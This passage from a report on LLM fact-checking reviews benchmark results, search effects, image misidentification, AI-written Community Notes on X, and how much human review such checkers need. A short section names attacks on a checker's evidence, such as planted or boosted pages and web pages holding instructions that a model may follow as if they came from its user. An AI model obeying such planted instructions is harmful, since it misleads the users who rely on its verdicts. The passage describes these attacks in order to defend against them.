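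Models differ most when they have to find the evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports this pattern for six models on 1,913 Japanese claims. On questions about recent news in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 90% with OpenAI's search tool, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% with Anthropic's. The benchmark didn't limit how much either tool could search, so the gap reflects the search tools as well as the models.

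In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models rated 1,000 claims submitted by users. For 63% of the claims, the models did not all give the same rating. If each claim has only one correct rating, at least 630 of the 5,000 ratings were wrong, an average error rate of at least 12.6%. Some of these disagreements may be between neighbouring ratings, which would matter less than a disagreement between true and false.

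Tests on new claims can also make models look better than they are. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some claims in recent fact-checks concern historical events or long-established policies, so a model can judge them from its training data. Such claims don't test how it would handle events too recent to be in that data, such as a flood that happened this morning.

### Do the weaknesses found in 2025 persist?

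In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two models write news stories containing errors, then divided the stories into 1,337 claims. When GPT-4o judged 697 claims from its own stories without search, it gave a wrong verdict, faulty reasoning or no verdict for 80% of the local claims and 39% of the national or international ones. The researchers then repeated the test on the same claims with Google search results.

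| Result | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict and reasoning, all claims | 49% | 69% |
| Correct verdict and reasoning, true claims | 87% | 67% |
| Correct verdict and reasoning, false claims | 38% | 70% |
| Wrong verdict, all claims | 4.7% | 13% |
| No verdict, all claims | 45% | 16% |

Search closed the gap between GPT-4o's performance on true and false claims, but partly by making it worse on the true ones. Search also raised the share of its verdicts that were wrong from about 9% to 16%. Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts.

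Language made a large difference too. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested models without search on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-3.5's error rate was 50% in Serbian and 46% in Arabic, but 17% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. GPT-4o was more accurate, at 73%, but this excludes the 43% of claims on which it gave no verdict. It was correct on about 42% of all the claims.

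Oddly, GPT-4o did better on claims made after its training data ended (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). Some of the later claims may have concerned older events. Saju and colleagues also suggest that models may judge claims partly by plausibility and tone, the same kind of shortcut that misleads text detectors.

Newer models seem to have improved most on false claims. *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (NewsGuard, 2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show how much the models improved.

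Both October studies show that AI systems still have trouble with changing facts, and Full Fact's finding about the parts of the UK suggests that local detail is still a weakness. It is less clear whether current models still do badly on claims in Serbian or Arabic. DW describes a 2025 study by public broadcasters in which almost half of the answers four AI assistants gave about news had a significant problem, regardless of language, but that study doesn't settle the question.

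### Can chatbots identify news photographs?

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Reporters put neutral questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Of the 33 listed errors that the chatbots made before the articles were published, 27 concerned pictures or video. In 14 of these, a chatbot accepted a fake or edited picture or clip as real, and in the other 13 it misidentified a picture or clip, usually a genuine one.

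One of the genuine pictures showed a traffic jam in Armenia. Grok identified it as people trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023. Either answer would give a real photograph a false caption. A perfect synthetic image detector wouldn't have prevented these errors, because the picture wasn't AI-generated.

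A chatbot can also discredit good evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact published its article.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the trial provides no error rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used a developer interface instead of the normal ChatGPT service and supplied links to posts instead of the image files. The objection about links is serious, because a chatbot that can't open a link has to guess from the words around it. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test, which Google ran after Full Fact had contacted it. Several chatbots had already corrected themselves by using the charity's published articles, so Google's result may show only that Gemini could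 find a finished fact-check.

### AI-written Community Notes

X has allowed AI systems to propose Community Notes since September 2025, but users' ratings still decide which notes appear. The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it worked in June 2026. They run Community Notes, so their account is not independent.

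The system finds posts partly through users, who can formally request a note or reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?" A single such question can put a post in the largest of four feeds that AI writers read. That feed averaged about 24,400 posts a day. The table shows that feed over 28 days.

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the largest feed | 682,889 |
| Passed a model that predicts whether a post will get a helpful note | 116,649 |
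| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted after automated quality checks | 8,981 |
| Had a submitted note that users rated helpful | 946 |

Users found a note helpful on 10.5% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted one. The rate for the other main feeds was between 7.9% and 10.5%. Another model monitors the early ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

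The prediction model saves a lot of work but discards some important posts. Before filtering, the feed contained 73.4% of the posts on X for which people had written helpful notes. Afterwards it contained 55.8%, so the filter removed about a quarter of those that had been in the feed.

The Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that users found helpful. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones, so AI and human writers mostly covered different posts.

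An outside test had more mixed results. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Users rated 13.1% of its 1,614 notes helpful, compared with 18.0% of 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Timing explains part of the difference. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among users who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on average (0.21 against 0.18).

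The AI writer did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, probably because it lacked reverse image search and a watermark checker. It could also be poor at deciding whether a claim deserved a check, even when it researched the claim well. Raters marked its notes "not needed" more often than human-written ones (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because it had corrected a joke or an opinion.

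A "helpful" rating shows agreement among users, which isn't the same as accuracy. X has since begun involving people while notes are still being drafted. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), Grok has also drafted notes since February 2026, which contributors improve by rating them and suggesting changes.

### When generated pages become evidence

An automated checker depends on what its search returns, and generative models can produce web pages as easily as posts. If somebody publishes a generated picture of a flood in Hereford and three machine-written news stories about it, a checker that searches for the flood will find three reports that agree with each other.

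The danger lies in treating them as independent. If independent pages are each four times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false,

odds after reading = odds before × 4ⁿ

where n is the number of pages. Starting from a probability of 10%, three independent reports raise it to 88%. If two of the reports merely copied the third, the probability should rise only to 31%. If the same person would have published all three whether or not there was a flood, it should stay at 10%.

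Wei and colleagues describe other ways to corrupt the evidence. An attacker can plant pages in the collection that a checker searches, change a page so that it ranks higher, or word a claim so that the search returns misleading material. A page can also contain instructions that a language model may follow as if they came from its user.

Fake material can contaminate an AI checker's answers even when nobody is attacking the checker. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Chatbot answers can also become sources. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to an answer from Grok.

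In the test Huo reported, chatbots mostly resisted propaganda that was already online, which is evidence against the bleakest view. But a search can often find published rebuttals of well-known state propaganda, while a newly invented story has none. Human fact-checks help to supply these rebuttals, and Full Fact says better chatbot answers are one reason to keep working on persistent false claims.

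### Who should give the verdict?

The main argument for automating most verdicts is the volume of claims. Most false claims never receive a human check, so the alternative to an imperfect machine verdict is often no verdict. X has gone furthest toward automation, but its human raters still decide whether a note is published. Without human raters, a system that gave 100,000 verdicts a day with 95% accuracy would publish 5,000 wrong ones, far more than fact-checkers could find and correct.

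A more cautious policy is to automate only repeats and easy cases. *Large language models require curated context for reliable political fact-checking* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Each model had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%, enough to take a score from 0.20 to 0.67. People had already checked the claims in those articles, so the result is strong evidence for automating repeats but weak evidence for automating new claims. The system can still get a repeat wrong if it matches the claim to the wrong article or if the facts have changed since the original check.

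Full Fact argues that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers or human judgement. An organisation that publishes a verdict must be able to defend it to the person it concerns, and many of the cases that matter most are new, local or visual. Human review takes staff time, even if machines do the research. Suppose a full check takes four hours, reviewing a machine's draft takes one, and the machine performs like GPT-4o with search. Out of 100 claims, it would draft 84 verdicts, of which 13 would be wrong, and decline the other 16. Staff would spend 84 hours on review, 52 on redoing the wrong verdicts and 64 on the declined claims, for a total of 200 hours instead of 400. Doubling a team's output is valuable, but it would still leave most claims unchecked.

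Under each policy, triage has to assign work as well as rank it.

| Policy | Machine's work | People's work | What triage must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate most verdicts | Checks and publishes | Handle appeals, samples and declined claims | Which claims are too risky to publish without a person |
| Automate repeats and easy cases | Applies existing checks and settles claims with clear official data | Check new, local, visual and fast-changing claims | Whether a claim is really a repeat or really easy |
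| Keep every verdict human | Searches and drafts | Review every draft and decide | Which claims get a person's time, and which need a full check instead of a review |

Automating any verdict requires a system that declines in the right cases. In the example of 100 claims, staff would automatically receive the 16 that the machine declined, but not the 13 it got wrong, because those verdicts would look just like the 71 right ones. A team that no longer reviewed every draft would have to check a random sample of the machine's verdicts to estimate how many were wrong, and assign the kinds of claim with the most errors to people.
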